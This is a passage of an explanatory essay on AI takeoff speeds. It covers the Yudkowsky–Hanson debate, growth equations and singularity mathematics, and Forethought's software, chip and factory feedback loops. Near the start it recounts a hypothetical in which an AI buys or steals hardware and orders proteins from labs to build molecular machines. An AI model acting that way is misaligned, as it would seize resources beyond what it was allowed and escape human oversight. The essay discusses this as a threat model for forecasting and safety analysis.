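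A *k* slightly above 1 produces an "intelligence combustion", a view Yudkowsky roughly attributed to Hanson. On this view, world economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades even though very clever people keep reinvesting their discoveries, and AIs would join this process gradually. No single AI would matter much compared with an economy of seven billion people. Hanson expected the economy to eventually reach a doubling time of between a month and a year.

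The third outcome is the "intelligence explosion", in which *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short. An AI rewrites its software, then buys or steals far more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time it runs out of quick improvements, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the proteins to build molecular machines, and soon has its own advanced technology.

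Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, each step should have taken far longer than the one before. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified", but thought a more careful analysis led to about the same conclusion.

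He drew a different lesson from brain size. A large brain has drawbacks, so natural selection enlarges it only if the extra tissue helps the animal leave more descendants. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his announcement of the paper, he argued that the growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence that extra tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably because the wiring had improved. He didn't think this growth directly showed how much a bigger brain increases intelligence.

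This record may not show how difficult each step was. Yudkowsky himself had written in 2002 that successive gains in intelligence and language tended to increase the selection pressure for more of both. If that pressure rose at each stage, the later steps could have been much more difficult without taking longer. The record also stops at human intelligence, and the steps beyond it might be easier or harder.

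The paper left its central question open. Yudkowsky wanted each side to state the curve of returns it assumed and say which facts about evolution, chess programs or computer chips would prove that curve wrong. He also listed other questions that needed work, including the minimum conditions for starting an explosion and whether it would happen in one place or across the world. He doubted that anyone could work out when it would happen.

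### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave them something new to argue about. Its program AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. LessWrong has both Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from 21 October, and Hanson's response from the next day, *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?*

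Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero's success favoured his side. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and DeepMind built a stronger player without using any of it. As Yudkowsky read Hanson, such knowledge should have prevented rapid gains, and a single laboratory should have needed components from a market of other developers. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design and came from one company. He acknowledged that it didn't redesign itself, but concluded that AI could improve startlingly fast even without recursive self-improvement.

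Hanson was unconvinced. Computer scientists had long been producing simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an excellent new tool of this kind, but he thought human-level AI would need a great many such tools, and one more was little evidence of how many it would need.

Hanson was right that one game was weak evidence about general intelligence. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate as many practice games as needed and score them perfectly, which isn't possible in most research. But Yudkowsky had found a good counterexample to the idea that a machine must start with human expertise in order to surpass it.

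### The argument on huge computing clusters

Companies now make their most capable AI systems by training neural networks on enormous clusters of computers, which neither side had anticipated. The seed AI argument fits these systems surprisingly well in some respects and not at all in others.

The worst misjudgement was about computing power. In the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: making microsingularities* that if someone created a seed AI right then, the world's existing computers would probably either be enough for a hard takeoff or be useless. In *Re: AI over the Internet*, he wrote that he expected software to be the main constraint. He thought that once an AI was good enough to take off using the whole internet, it would need only a few more months of progress to do so on the machine its programmers had used. But even the fastest supercomputer of 2001 would have needed thousands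 of years to train GPT-4. Better algorithms reduce the computing power required, but hardware has clearly mattered too.

In 2002, a small project could hope to rent hundreds of times more computing power after one good result. A company that already trains on some of the world's largest clusters can't do the same, because it would need new chips, data centres and electricity supplies. Adding computing power is therefore now a slow part of the feedback loop that Yudkowsky compared to a reactor.

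The idea of an AI that edits its own mind also needs revising. A seed AI was supposed to understand its own source code, but the Alignment Forum's *recursive self improvement* lists neural networks among the designs that would have more trouble improving themselves. A modern system's abilities are spread across billions of numbers that nobody, including the system, can read like a program. However, the software that trains the network is ordinary code. An AI can improve that code to help produce a better successor, which can then do the same. Good's loop is still possible in this form, although each round may include a training run that lasts months.

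That undermines the original reason for expecting a takeoff in days or hours. Suppose each round doubles an AI's capability. Three rounds then raise it eightfold, which takes three hours if each round lasts an hour, but a year if each lasts four months. An AI could still shorten the rounds by finding improvements that don't require training a new system from scratch, and some feedback loops in use today work this way.

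Yudkowsky's account of how AI would take over its own development from people has held up better. He expected AI to become useful for this work well before it matched people overall, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he called source code "the natural domain of AI". Researchers do now use AI to write code for new AI systems. This supports the case for a gradual takeoff, which Christiano later made, at least as much as the case for a sudden one, because AI speeds up the research before it can do it alone.

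Both were partly right about whether one project could outpace the rest of the world. Training is so expensive that only a few companies remain at the front, an example of the inequality of resources on Hanson's list. A small private team with a clever program is no longer a plausible leader. The leading companies depend on outside suppliers for chips, hire each other's researchers, and learn from each other's published work and products, all of which helps rivals catch up.

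Modern systems only partly fit each man's account of where ability comes from. A single training method produces a system that can translate, write programs and prove theorems, which is closer to Yudkowsky's few powerful ideas than to Hanson's large collection of specialized tools. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, these systems start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they depend heavily on the knowledge that Hanson thought mattered. They could surpass people faster if they relied less on that writing and more on practice they generate themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did. But that requires tasks on which a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

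## Can AI capability literally grow along a vertical line?

Yudkowsky wanted each side to state the curve of returns it assumed. A few researchers had already written down such curves, and some of their equations reach infinity in a finite time. Hardly anyone expects real AI to follow one of these curves to infinity. By Ord's analysis, AI wouldn't even head towards infinity unless each round of improvement could become arbitrarily short, which he thinks very unlikely. AI could still improve dangerously fast along a curve that never becomes vertical.

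### The growth equation

The simplest models assume that the speed at which AI improves depends only on how capable it already is. If *A* is capability on some scale, they say that *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to a power *p*, the growth exponent:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the rate at which *A* rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace (unrelated to the *k* of Fermi's reactor).

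Suppose *A* doubles. If *p* is 0, AI keeps improving at the same speed, and the graph is a straight line. If *p* is 1, AI improves twice as fast. Its percentage growth rate stays the same, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *p* is 2, AI improves four times as fast. Its percentage growth rate has doubled, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Andreas Ehn's example of an asymptote.

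The same thing happens for any *p* above 1, although the doublings shorten more slowly if *p* is below 2 and more quickly if it is above 2. If *A* starts at A0, it passes every finite level before the date

t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

For example, let A0 be 1 and *k* be 0.5 a year, so that AI always starts out gaining half a unit a year:

| Growth exponent *p* | *A* after one year | When *A* becomes infinite |
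|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | never |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | after 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | after 4 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | after 2 years |

After one year, the curves for 1 and 1.2 differ by less than 3 percent. After nine years, *A* is about 90 on the first curve and 100,000 on the second, which becomes infinite after ten years.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to world population. They used 24 estimates for years from 0 to 1958, and the best fit had a growth exponent of about 2, according to the mathematician Brad Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* By their equation, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

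Von Foerster said that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that he didn't really believe this and was using the equation to draw attention to population growth. The exact day can't have been serious either, because the fit was uncertain by more than five years in each direction. Doomsday would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, since a note in his book *Understanding Understanding* (2003) gives his birth date as 13 November 1911.

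The idea behind the curve was reasonable, though. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed that a larger population produces more inventions, which allow the world to feed a still larger population. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports that Kremer tested this and found that the population's growth rate had historically been proportional to its size, which is what an exponent of 2 means.

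Sandberg dates the break with the curve to 1970. The equation required the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but around then it began to fall. The population took much longer to drop below the curve, because it had been growing faster than the equation required. In 1994, as Willms notes, there were still slightly more people than the equation predicted. By 2016 it predicted about 17 billion, but there were about 7.5 billion. On the doomsday date, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

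Population growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children. One explanation in the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* is that the equation has no limit on resources, but running out of food was not the main cause of the slowdown. Sandberg describes a proposal that parents have moved towards investing more in each child, which may help technology advance even as it slows population growth. He also describes a revised model that removes the infinity by accounting for how slowly humans reproduce. In the original equation, with an exponent of 2, each doubling takes half the time left until doomsday, so with one year left the population would have to double in six months, which is less than the nine months a pregnancy takes.

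### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

A computer program can be copied in far less than the nine months a human pregnancy takes. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen once machines could do computer science about as well as people. Computing power per dollar was doubling roughly every four years. He assumed this pace was proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, so doubling the community would cut the doubling time to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

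In these equations, the community becomes infinite after a time that depends on spending. If a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price.

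Solomonoff guessed that a computer as powerful as a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand of them would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but only 100 million after forty years of falling prices. If people then spent ten million dollars a year, the equations would reach infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. Solomonoff didn't take this literally, because he thought infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years.

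Ord gives a simpler version of Solomonoff's model, in which every doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the artificial researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year and so on, as in Ehn's series, and computer speed becomes infinite at year 4.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how strong such a loop had to be. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people alone produce knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers produce the knowledge, their speed becomes infinite. If both contribute, knowledge grows steadily at first, then looks exponential for a while, and then becomes infinite.

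He thought this assumption was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. If total computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, growth again reaches infinity in a finite time. Computing power could follow the square of knowledge if each computer's power and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge.

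*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that growth reaches infinity in finite time even when the exponent lies between these two cases, which Moravec had not expected. If the exponent is 1 + 1/n, and both *A* and *k* start at 1, growth reaches infinity at time *n*. An exponent of 1.01 takes 100 units of time, and one of 1.001 takes 1,000. The date moves later as the exponent approaches 1, but it stays finite for any exponent above 1.

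Hal Finney, who had worked out similar equations, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating so many computers and people. Another member of the mailing list complained that people doing such exercises were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

Recent models do start from that research, and they include both of Finney's worries. Ord takes the standard equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology:

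dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β reflects how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. If the number of researchers is fixed, technology can't sustain even exponential growth.

AI changes this because better software allows the same computers to run more artificial researchers. Suppose *A* now measures the efficiency of AI software, *C* is the available computing power, and AI does all the research. Then *L* equals *C* times *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation and holding *C* fixed gives the growth equation again, with *p* equal to 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *p* is 1.2 and the model reaches infinity. If β is 0.9, *p* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. The outcome depends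 on whether adding researchers speeds up progress by more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slows it, and estimates of this are uncertain.

Some economists avoid equations that can reach infinity because they consider infinite knowledge impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict, because a model needn't hold forever to be useful. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists still use it where it fits. In the example with an exponent of 1.2, *A* grows 100,000-fold before the final year. If real AI followed that curve for nine years and then diverged from it, the model would have correctly predicted nearly everything people cared about.

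### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

All of these models use powers of *A*, and with powers there is nothing between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity. A different equation can produce something in between. The best-known example is

dA/dt = kA log(A)

Because log(*A*) rises as *A* does, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But log(*A*) rises so slowly that *A* never becomes infinite. Suppose *A* starts at 10 and *k* is such that *A* becomes 100 after a year. *A* is squared each year, so it is 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, and therefore infinitely many years.

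More generally, when *A* grows at speed f(*A*), gaining one more unit takes about 1/f(*A*) units of time. If these times have a finite sum over every level from the start to infinity, that sum gives the date of the singularity. With *A*², the times shrink quickly enough for the sum to be finite. With *A* log(*A*) they don't, but Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to make the sum finite.

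Ord describes how *A* log(*A*) could arise, though exponents exactly on such a border may look too special to matter. If *A* is the number of artificial researchers, and each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, the *A* comes from their number and the logarithm from the learning. Ord later discovered that Ray Kurzweil had defended the same equation with much the same reasoning. Kurzweil is more closely associated with the word "singularity" than almost anyone, but he thought a mathematical one unlikely because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

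Ord considers this middle zone narrow, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of it. But the zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time that improvements take. Otherwise, he would have treated it as a footnote.

### Each round of improvement takes time

The growth equation assumes that every gain in capability immediately speeds up further gains. But an AI that thinks of a better training method must wait for someone to train a system with it. Improvement therefore comes in rounds, and the researchers, human or artificial, are no better during a round than they were at its start.

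If growth happens in separate rounds, *A* is finite after any number of them, because each round adds only a finite amount. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. *A* is then 2 after one round, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. After ten rounds it has more than 200 digits. If every round takes a year, *A* never becomes infinite, whereas in the continuous equation, adding A² per unit of time leads to infinity after one unit.

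The only way to reach infinity is to fit infinitely many rounds into a limited time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, Ord calls the time that one round takes the "generation time" and proves what he calls the singularity theorem. *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total, and
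- the gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and they add only a finite amount to *A*. If the gains have a finite total, *A* stays below a fixed limit even after infinitely many rounds, as with the machines in the objection to Good that never gain more than 100 points. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and *A* passes every finite level before that date.

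Halving the generation time each round satisfies the first condition, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on comes to 2. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly to satisfy it. Their total takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 10, but it eventually passes every number.

If generation times shrink too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gains. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies *A* by 2^A. *A* becomes unimaginably large within a few rounds but never reaches a singularity. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to *A*. If the first round takes a year, the first million rounds take about 13 years and add only about 14 units to *A*. Yet this loop does have a singularity, with *A* becoming infinite after about 100 years. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor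 guide to how fast it will be in the meantime.

A shrinking doubling time isn't enough for vertical growth either. If each round takes a year and squares *A*, the doubling time falls towards zero, because a single round soon contains thousands of doublings. But only a finite number of rounds can happen in any finite time, so *A* never becomes infinite.

Ord thinks it "highly unlikely" that people or AI could shorten generation times without limit. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out unless the underlying model changes too. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. AI could greatly shorten many of these times, but each probably has some minimum.

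Suppose no doubling in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now takes a month, as does every later one. By the end of year 4, when it would have become infinite without the minimum, capability has grown 64-fold. It then grows about 4,000-fold a year. With a minimum of six months, capability has grown only 16-fold by the end of year 4 and then grows fourfold a year. No realistic minimum allows a singularity, but its length greatly affects how fast capability grows.

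Ord expects that an explosion would probably have a similar shape. Capability would grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then super-exponentially as AI shortened the rounds, then exponentially again but much faster. It would then level off at a ceiling, which might be far below the best possible intelligence if, for example, the AI ran short of suitable training data.

### Infinite by what measure?

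Capability has no natural unit, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a chess program gains 400 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each year. Both descriptions are correct, so it makes little sense to ask whether the program is "really" improving linearly or exponentially.

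If a quantity has a singularity, meaning that it goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. Ord concludes that researchers looking for singular growth needn't choose between a measure and its logarithm, although the choice can determine whether growth counts as super-exponential.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. One example is the average number of tasks an AI completes between failures. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time fails once in every 10 tasks. At 99 percent it fails once in 100, and at 99.9 percent once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the AI has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where early equations gave an infinity that physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

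METR's "time horizon", a widely cited measure of AI progress, has a similar weakness. It is the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Even an infinite time horizon would show only that the AI could do tasks of the kind METR tests, however long they were. The AI might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Ord also doubts that progress on such a measure would itself do much to shorten generation times.

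The models based on Jones's equation measure the efficiency of software, so they predict an explosion in the amount of artificial labour. Ord thinks this may understate what could happen, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. But unlimited labour might not produce unlimited ability. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and AI might stop improving at other tasks.

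### What measurements can and can't settle

Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10 percent one month and 20 percent the next, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Capability grows about 310-fold in the first year but never becomes infinite. In the growth equation, however, a rising percentage rate means that *p* is above 1 and that capability will become infinite.

Measurements over a limited period can't show whether a singularity will happen, because that depends on growth at every later level. Growth that looks weak now could later speed up enough to produce one, and growth that looks explosive could be limited by a minimum generation time. Von Foerster's curve fitted nearly two thousand years of population data well, but the growth rate turned down within about ten years. Someone watching only the total population would have taken over thirty years to notice.

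Measurements near the border are especially hard to interpret. In the table above, the result after one year is less than 3 percent higher with an exponent of 1.2 than with an exponent of 1, and measures of AI capability are much less precise than that. Ord still counts faster-than-proportional growth as some evidence for an explosion. He also recommends watching how the growth exponent changes, and how far and how quickly generation times fall. He suggests governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

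However, growth doesn't need to be singular, or even super-exponential, to be dangerous. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. The curve keeps its shape, but each year brings a decade of progress at the old pace. A company three months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress, and people would have a tenth of the time to notice and respond to problems.

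Solomonoff worried about the same thing in 1985, when he considered a scientific community a hundred times as large as the existing one. He listed the new ideas and inventions of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. He wrote that any one of them might take a person years to understand.

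## Which feedback loops could drive a takeoff?

AI could speed up its own development in several ways, some much faster than others. If AI finds a better training method, a company can use it in the next system it trains. If AI designs a better chip, factories have to make it first, and using robots to make more chips requires building the robots and the factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore distinguishes three feedback loops. The last column below gives its rough estimates of how much each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits.

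| Loop | What AI does | Main delay in each round | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training material and ways of using trained systems | Training a new system: about 3 months | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better machines for making them | Refitting factories and making the chips: many months | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Building the factories: years | 10^5-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

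### From better software to more factories

In the software loop, AI does the work of a lab's researchers and engineers, and each new system helps to design the next. Some changes don't need a full training run. The lab might give an existing system better tools or a little extra training, and test the result within a day. Once these quick gains run out, the pace depends on how long it takes to train a new system.

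Forethought expects labs to automate this loop first, because the work happens entirely on computers and labs can train AI on records of how their own staff do it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that the loop needs no new hardware, so it doesn't depend on whether AI could get better chips built quickly enough, a question sceptics often raise. A company could repeat the loop many times in its own data centres without waiting for a supplier. Progress would slow if improvements became too hard to find, or if the company ran short of computing power to test them.

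In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Better chips do more calculations for the same money and electricity, so labs can train better systems, which then work on the next chips. Factories can often start printing a new chip design straight away, but an improvement to ASML's machines takes longer because someone has to build and install the new machines. This research would also be harder to automate than software research, because the specialists don't work at AI labs, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and have to test their ideas in the physical world.

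The chip production loop works by making more chips, even if the chips don't get any better. Robots mine the materials, then build and run the factories, and labs use the extra chips to train AI that designs better robots. Forethought expects this loop to start last because it involves many kinds of physical work and robotics has progressed slowly. Once it starts, though, it is the least likely of the loops to fade, because doubling the number of robots roughly doubles how many new ones they can build, unless raw materials become scarce.

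Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, Forethought estimates that the software loop, the fastest of the three, has about a 50 percent chance of producing accelerating progress on its own, compared with about 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

### How far each loop could go

The estimates of physical limits come from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The software estimate starts from the human brain, which performs very roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations, matching the brain's efficiency would reduce that 100,000-fold. AI could probably do better than the brain, since people spend little of their lives studying and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought guesses that this would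 multiply the gain by another 10^4 to 10^10, and uses the middle of that range, 10^7, to get 10^12 overall. This figure is very uncertain, because it assumes that an operation on a chip is as useful as one in a brain and because the guess about improving on the brain covers a millionfold range.

The limit for chip technology has a firmer basis in physics. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, called Landauer's limit, and one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. If each operation erases about ten bits, an ideal chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips do about 10^13, so the limit allows a roughly three-million-fold improvement. However, the present kind of chip could probably improve only about 200-fold, and going further would require a new kind.

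Energy limits chip production. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. If their share rose a hundredfold, and solar panels on Earth captured 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now, the world could run 300,000 times as much AI hardware. Capturing the sun's entire output would allow about a billion times more than that.

The possible gains in ability are smaller than these numbers make them sound. Forethought thinks that if effective compute keeps improving AI as it has so far, taking software to its limit would produce about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with each jump taking roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Progress could also stop far short of that limit.

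### An economy that builds its own workers

AI and robots could also expand industry as a whole, building the mines, power stations and factories that make more robots and chips. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast such an economy could grow. The calculation uses United States government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each one holds. Binder applies von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes into expanding. Assuming robots and computers replace all the workers, Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years when construction time is included.

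The present economy can't grow like this because new factories need new workers, who can't be manufactured. Robots would remove that limit, and Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few such robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

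Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because workers from the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. Oil is a more definite constraint. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), a more technical account of the same method, estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would stretch the doubling time towards two years.

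Readers of that post also disagreed about chips. The reply was that chip production accounts for only a small part of the equipment a robot economy needs, so it could expand fast enough. One reader doubted that any amount of money could speed up such a complex industry, with its long lead times. A chip shortage would matter more for a takeoff than a steel shortage, because the supply of chips limits how many AIs can run.

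Binder assumes no new technology, so the economy he models grows exponentially and its AI doesn't improve. If AI also improved the machinery, growth would be faster than exponential, but it's unclear how fast it could get. Forethought observes that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days, which at least shows that physical things can multiply that quickly. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that this is weak evidence about machines. The group finds it plausible that automated research would improve AI very quickly, but complains that forecasters have thought much harder about how good AI might become than about how difficult particular technologies are to build.

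### Jumps that happen only once

AI's impact could also jump without any feedback loop. The simplest way is for a company to train a system and then run many copies of it on the same chips.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a rough example. In 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. About 480,000 of these ran its models, which produced around 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so by that measure the models were doing the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used many more tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks, which suggests a figure between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

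If OpenAI stopped training and experimenting and used the other 620,000 chips to run copies too, those chips would add about 9 million workers at the same rate, for a total of 16 million. By comparison, all the leading AI labs together had around 10,000 employees. The copies could do only what GPT-5 could do, which didn't include most of a researcher's job. But a system that could do the whole job might have millions of copies at work almost immediately, even if the company kept some chips for experiments.

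A company can also run fewer copies of a model at a higher speed. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) suggests that it could in theory replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. Seven million workers at human speed would become 56,000 at 25 times human speed. Together they would do a fifth as much work, but each could do a year's reasoning in about two weeks, which would help with problems where every step depends on the one before. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, imagines millions of copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that they might have to wait for the physical world or for other software.

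A company can make these switches only once, because it soon runs out of chips to reassign. After that, the workforce grows as the company gets more chips or makes its AI cheaper to run, which can still be very fast. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates from recent trends that the number of AIs the available chips could run was growing about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 7 million workers would become 175 million in a year. AI has continued to get cheaper, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

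A "hardware overhang" could also cause a jump. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and the software arrives 20 years after a company could first have afforded to run one human-level AI. The same budget would then pay for about 1,000 of them.

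Sandberg and the researcher Carl Shulman concluded that a takeoff would be more gradual if human-level AI arrived early, as Sandberg explains in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is easy to develop, AI arrives early and needs some of the largest computers anyone can afford. Little hardware is left for extra copies, so at first the takeoff can go only as fast as hardware improves. If the software is hard to develop, AI arrives late, when hardware is plentiful, and the takeoff is sharp. Sandberg thought it was difficult to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

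Today's leading companies look more like the early case, since they train on enormous clusters and have plenty of uses for every chip. But a much more efficient kind of AI could turn those chips into an overhang. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects this to happen. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, and that an undiscovered, more brain-like design could reach human level using about one gaming graphics chip, even for training. The world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such AIs, and he expects a very sharp takeoff even without recursive self-improvement.

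Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, which shows that an efficient design is possible but not that researchers will find one suddenly. He concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely come from sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier.

### Which loop comes first, and who gains

Forethought describes three ways the loops might follow one another. In its "gradual" scenario, better software and chip designs aren't enough to accelerate progress, so a takeoff can't start until robots and factories are in place. AI at first improves at about its 2020 to 2024 pace, but eventually its effective compute doubles in months or less. In the "bumpy" scenario, the software loop quickly multiplies effective compute about a thousandfold, roughly another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and then slows down. The next big gains come only with the chip loops. In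 the "rapid" scenario, the software loop multiplies effective compute a millionfold or more within months. The resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster, so the chip loops take over before the software gains run out.

A takeoff driven by software would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms. Forethought thinks it would most likely happen in the United States, and that a single company might gain a large lead. Hanson had listed dependence on suppliers as one reason competitors stay close together, but a company improving its AI through software could make a lot of progress before it needed anything new from a supplier.

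If progress also depended on better chips, the countries that make chips or the machines that print them, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would have more influence. If it depended on building factories, China and the Gulf states might gain, because they can expand industry quickly and have fewer rules to slow them down. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build human-level AI but still win the race to industrial dominance. A head start would matter a great deal, because if economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival.

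Forethought expects the industrial route to spread power most widely, because many companies and countries would take part. But this wouldn't necessarily give ordinary people more power. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped to keep rulers accountable. Rulers who get their money from oil can already ignore their people, and he fears that full automation could put every government in that position.

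## Is the software loop strong enough to keep accelerating?

The loop might be strong enough, but the best estimates fall close to the border between speeding up and slowing down. Researchers have estimated how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if this number is above one, and most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2. Those estimates come from years in which companies also bought far more chips, so they may overstate what AI researchers could achieve with only the chips a company already has.

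### The standard model

The standard model is the version of Jones's equation in which AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can supply twice as much research labour. That multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same as a growth exponent *p* above 1. Researchers usually report a ratio instead:

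r = λ/β

This ratio, called the research returns, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is more convenient than *p* because researchers can estimate it from past data without knowing λ and β separately.

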